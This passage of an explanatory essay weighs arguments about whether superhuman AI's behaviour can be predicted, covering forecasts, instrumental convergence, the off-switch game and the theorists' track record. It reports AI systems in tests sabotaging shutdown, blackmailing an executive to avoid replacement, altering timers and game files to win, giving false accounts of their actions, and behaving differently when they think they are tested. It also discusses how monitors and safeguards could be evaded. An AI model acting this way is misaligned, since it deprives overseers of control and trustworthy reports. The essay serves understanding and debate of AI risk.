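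Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their written reasons as the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

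A forecaster's record on other questions does not show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

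Those figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. Only the 1,000 or so questions about events with a chance below 1% would matter, and researchers could collect that many. The harder problem is that skill at predicting rare floods or engine failures may not carry over to AI.

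Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing AI models, but they don't mind researchers making the forecasts. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful.

The argument also doesn't rule out conditional claims. Someone who cannot justify an estimate of 10% over one of 1% might still be able to show that a certain kind of machine would be dangerous if anyone built it. That would require a sound theory of the machine, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has.

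### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superhuman AI will drive humanity extinct if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, and that they can predict this without predicting how it will happen. Quirk quotes two of their examples of such predictions in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We can predict that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose without knowing which numbers will win, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without being able to calculate where each molecule will go. They call predictions like these, including their own about extinction, "easy calls".

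Physicists can be sure the ice will melt because almost all possible arrangements of its molecules are melted ones, and long experience supports treating those arrangements as equally likely. The corresponding claim about AI would be that almost all the goals a trained system might have would lead it to get rid of people. Even if this is true of imaginable goals in general, developers don't pick a goal at random. They reward helpful behaviour, test the result and train again, so the outcome is easy to predict only for someone who knows which goals training produces.

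Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a comparison from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet people ended up craving ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. They argue that an AI that behaves well in training may likewise turn out to want something strange once it has more options. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, answers that no engineer supervised evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes. Emergent misalignment supports Yudkowsky and Soares to some extent, because it shows that training can change a model in ways its developers did not intend, but it doesn't show that such changes are nearly always fatal.

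Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superhuman AI could defeat humanity. He is less sure that it would choose to, but thinks nobody should build one whether the chance is 10% or 90%. He also lists a failed prediction from the book. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her airliner broke up about six miles above the ground in 1972, but she survived the fall. One such failure doesn't discredit the method, since predictions made with 99% confidence should fail once in a hundred times, but it does suggest using the method sparingly. In an older essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky himself wrote that propositions about the future that seem forced "should be relatively rare".

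Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later became a prominent voice warning about AI, was more cautious about such claims. His blog post *Superintelligence* responded to newspaper claims from January 2022, including one that AI would be a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. He thought no date had a scientific basis and that more precise forecasts deserved more suspicion. But he was confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, because human brains are machines that prove some level of intelligence is possible, and computers could have more memory and fewer biases. He was far from certain that AI could be wildly smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

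Bengio's argument from the human brain is a good one for the feasibility of human-level AI, but a weaker one for how capable the machines could become. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, complains in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that some AI safety circles treat superintelligence as an article of faith. Bengio's argument answers him only in part, because the brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible but doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it.

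### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that nobody can predict what a superhuman AI will do. The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
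4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

Predicting a superhuman AI's decisions would let a person match it only if she predicted every one. Top chess players choose the move a leading program ranks first more than half the time, and they still lose to it. A player with a 60% chance of predicting each move would predict 40 in a row about once in 700 million games. She would know a lot about what the program was likely to do but still play far worse than it.

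Yampolskiy accepts this limit. He claims only that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he says that statistical prediction remains possible. Engineers rarely need more than statistical prediction, and those who built the Chicago pile did not have to predict the path of each neutron.

The third step has a gap too. Someone can predict every move a chess program will make, without playing well herself, by running a copy in advance with the same settings. She could in principle predict a superhuman AI this way, but she would have to reproduce every input it was going to receive, and she would have to run it to find out whether running it was safe.

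Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. But seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code and was designed to be verified. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large trained model, or even a precise specification of harmless behaviour to check it against.

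### Predicting the winner

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relies on the familiar point that a weak chess player can expect to lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, without being able to predict its moves.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3,700, compared with a human record of 2,882. Under the rating formula, the highest-rated human player in history would score less than 1% of the points against it. The essay also argues that Stockfish still doesn't understand every position better than people do, which suggests that an AI could defeat people without being better than them at everything.

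In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explained what it takes to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In his example, a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure that they will arrive, which requires knowing that his friend wants to get him there and is competent to do it. A reader compared the friend to a thermostat, which holds a room at a set temperature although nobody can predict when the heating will come on. The same reader pointed out that people trust a chess champion to win because his record shows that he can.

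Superhuman AI has not been built, so it has no track record. The chess example therefore supports only the claim that such a machine, if built, would probably get whatever it was trying to get. To predict a catastrophe, theorists also need to know something about its goals.

### What most goals have in common

Theorists try to support claims about superhuman AI with instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off unless its makers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. He thought it would also try to get more computing power. Nick Bostrom later developed the idea, and Yampolskiy states it without proof, writing that "all sufficiently intelligent agents" will converge on such goals. That claim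 is too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to be switched off would not resist.

A claim about most goals is easier to defend than a claim about all goals. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal gives each outcome a random value, switching off is best only a quarter of the time. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, switching off is best only 1% of the time.

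In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They did not assume that values are random. They took any goal and considered all the goals that result from shuffling its values among the outcomes. In the situations they covered, at least as many of these goals favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. The theorem requires four main assumptions:

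- The machine always follows the best possible plan for its goal, and knows how its surroundings respond to its actions.
- The outcomes available after giving up an option match some of the outcomes available after keeping it.
- The goal concerns the outcomes themselves, and in the main results the machine cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.
- To apply the theorem to real machines, one must also assume that training is about as likely to produce one shuffled goal as another.

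The last assumption matters most here. If developers managed to train half of their systems to switch off on request, at least half would do so, however many other outcomes were available. Turner himself has since criticised people who use the theorem as evidence about trained models, which don't generally follow an optimal plan for any goal.

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a different theorem, about an agent that cares about only some regions of the universe. They showed that it will usually strip the other regions of resources if it gains more than it uses in doing so. The result depends on the agent being indifferent to what happens in those regions, which developers hope to prevent.

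Other theorists have used similar mathematics to reach a more comforting conclusion. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016, a robot is unsure whether its plan would help or harm a person, who can switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth 10 units to her if it helps and −10 if it harms her, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it will help. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth 6, because she stops the plan whenever it would harm her. A robot whose goal is to benefit her will therefore not disable the switch.

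In this example, the robot does better to wait as long as the person makes mistakes less often than it would by acting. A robot that is 60% sure its action is right will wait if she is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure will wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. So the theorem offers the least protection when the robot is very confident and people are fallible. It also assumes that the robot's goals match the person's, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

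*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard, defends the study of AI systems that cannot yet be built and compares it with early studies of spaceflight. Its example of agents that take over their own reward signal shows how such study can make progress. Theorists found this fault in one class of designs and proposed a different design before anyone could build either. In 2012 Hibbard argued that an agent would avoid the fault if its goal referred to its model of the world instead of the signal it receives.

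The comparison with spaceflight works less well for predicting real machines. Tsiolkovsky could have allowed for error in the weight of a rocket's tanks. The theorems about AI agents have no similar quantity to adjust, because a trained model may not be the kind of agent they describe. The theorems can show that a dangerous design is possible, but not that developers are likely to produce one.

### The theorists' record

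Some of the behaviour that theorists predicted has since appeared in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of sums and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Omohundro had predicted behaviour like this in 2008.

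Researchers at Google DeepMind then suggested that the model had simply received conflicting instructions and had put finishing the sums first. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. The model's original behavior fits the theory in one respect, because it protected itself to finish a task. But Omohundro's argument gave little reason to expect that a clear instruction would be enough to stop it.

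In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave each model control of an invented company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

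There is much better evidence that AI models cheat to obtain a reward, as Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had proved idealised agents would. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it was supposed to make a program run faster but altered the timer instead. Theorists had also warned about the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, which included giving false accounts of its own actions.

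These models, however, learned from text that includes stories about machines resisting shutdown and essays predicting that they would, so they may be imitating the predictions instead of reasoning their way to the same behaviour. The theorists would then be right partly for the wrong reason, as Frisch and Peierls were about the yield of an atomic bomb. The difference matters for more capable systems because developers might remove an imitated habit by changing the training text, but that wouldn't help if the behaviour follows from pursuing goals well.

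The same people have also made predictions that failed. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The table combines some of Garfinkel's examples with others, including a failed prediction by LeCun.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | Failed |
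| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | A superintelligence could predict how selected proteins fold | A narrow AI did this by 2020 |
| Omohundro, 2008 | AI with goals will resist being switched off unless its makers take care | Seen in some tests |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would probably make the breakthrough | Contradicted by progress so far |
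| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained only on text could not learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Failed within about a year |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone | Nobody can score it yet |

The 2008 prediction comes from Yudkowsky's long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which is collected in a book by the two of them. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, which have since been central to progress in AI. Yudkowsky also thought it plausible that, once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week, doubling about every two and a half hours.

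Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose choices between gambles follow certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some numerical value. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals relentlessly. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises something, so even a robot that twitches forever is consistent if it values twitching.

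Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that he had not properly supported the post's main conclusion, that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to other serious researchers. Commenters had also shown him a more favourable reading of the coherence arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people without a mixed record have usually made no big claims. Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative does not make a person's probability estimates reliable.

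Yudkowsky and other theorists identified problems years before anyone could observe them, as Hirschfelder did with fallout, but Yudkowsky's predictions of dates and of how AI would develop were poor. Not all of the theorists expected a catastrophe soon. Muehlhauser, who once ran the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed with LeCun that any catastrophe was probably decades away. LeCun admitted to TIME that the success of language models had surprised him too.

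The book's main prediction is also hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and an AI that behaves well doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares if it is less capable than the AI they warn about. They could reduce this problem by stating in advance which test results would make them less confident.

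### Programs that already beat people

Programs that are superhuman at one game are better evidence than invented examples because people can measure how well they play. They also show how a prediction about who will win can go wrong.

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo by playing against it many times. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround some of its stones and then surround KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo did not defend them until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

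Anyone who predicted these games from KataGo's rating would have been almost certain of the wrong winner. The rating was accurate for ordinary opponents but had not been validated against opponents like this one. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, and in 2024 researchers tested this defence and two others. Each resisted some known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

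Sceptics can take this as evidence that superhuman performance leaves gaps for people to exploit. But the attackers needed many practice games, and KataGo couldn't change its play when it began to lose. An AI in conflict with people might not let them practise, and a more general one might notice what they were doing. An AI that can practise against copies of people's defences might also find equally strange weaknesses in them.

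A weaker player can also beat a stronger one by changing the game. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to play against Stockfish, and OpenAI's o1-preview won a few games by editing the file that recorded the position. Stockfish could not prevent this because it could only choose chess moves. Starting resources also matter. In 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, but an ordinary club player can beat a top program that starts without its queen. Kraus makes the same point about superhuman AI when he writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". How well such an AI did against people would depend partly on what it controlled at the start.

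### The five conditions applied to superhuman AI

Both sides can appeal to known laws. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that people can at least rule out whatever physics forbids, such as an AI turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand energy production so well that a superintelligence would probably use methods they have at least considered. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that even a superhuman AI could not plan perfectly, because beyond some point in the future small uncertainties swamp any forecast, and more computing power doesn't help.

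The best answer from those who fear such an AI is that these bounds are loose. A tenth-century general who knew all the correct physics of his time could not have prepared for a twentieth-century army. A machine could also be dangerous without approaching any physical limit. Neither side has a tested law that predicts what such a machine would want. LeCun argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, citing orangutans, which are clever but have no such wish. He may be right, but a species that evolved to live alone is weak evidence about a machine trained to complete tasks.

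The second condition is that engineers can test the parts separately. Nobody can test a trained model's goals apart from the rest of it, because nobody knows which parts contain them. Kraus argues that people can instead strengthen and test the safeguards around the model. Companies can protect the files that contain its parameters, laboratories can refuse suspicious orders for biological material, and weaker models can scan its messages for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every barrier would face an opponent looking for a way around it. Testers can imitate such an opponent only up to their own level of skill, so stopping them would be encouraging but would not show that the barriers could stop a more skilled opponent.

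Researchers have scaling rules for a model's loss and some of its abilities, but not for how its goals change as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp change at some threshold, and compare it with the difference that a brain a few times larger made between chimpanzees and humans. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the change should be so sharp. If behaviour changes gradually, developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Researchers can measure how behaviour changes across existing models, so evidence could change minds on both sides.

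Safety margins are harder to define for an AI than for a bridge. LeCun thinks that writing the hard-wired objectives he proposes would be somewhat like writing laws. But legislators can amend a law after someone finds a loophole, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have that chance with an AI. A limit on what the AI can reach would be closer to the 15-megaton limit that protected the aircrews at Castle Bravo, because it would work whatever the AI's goals were. Developers would still have to enforce that limit, and enforcement can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot.

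The last condition is feedback from earlier devices of the same kind. LeCun's case is strongest here, because developers learn from every model they release, and millions of people find faults that no theorist predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that relying on tests of weaker AI is like testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. They also worry that an AI might behave well until it no longer had to.

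Researchers can look in existing models for early signs that an AI behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its private reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably a test.
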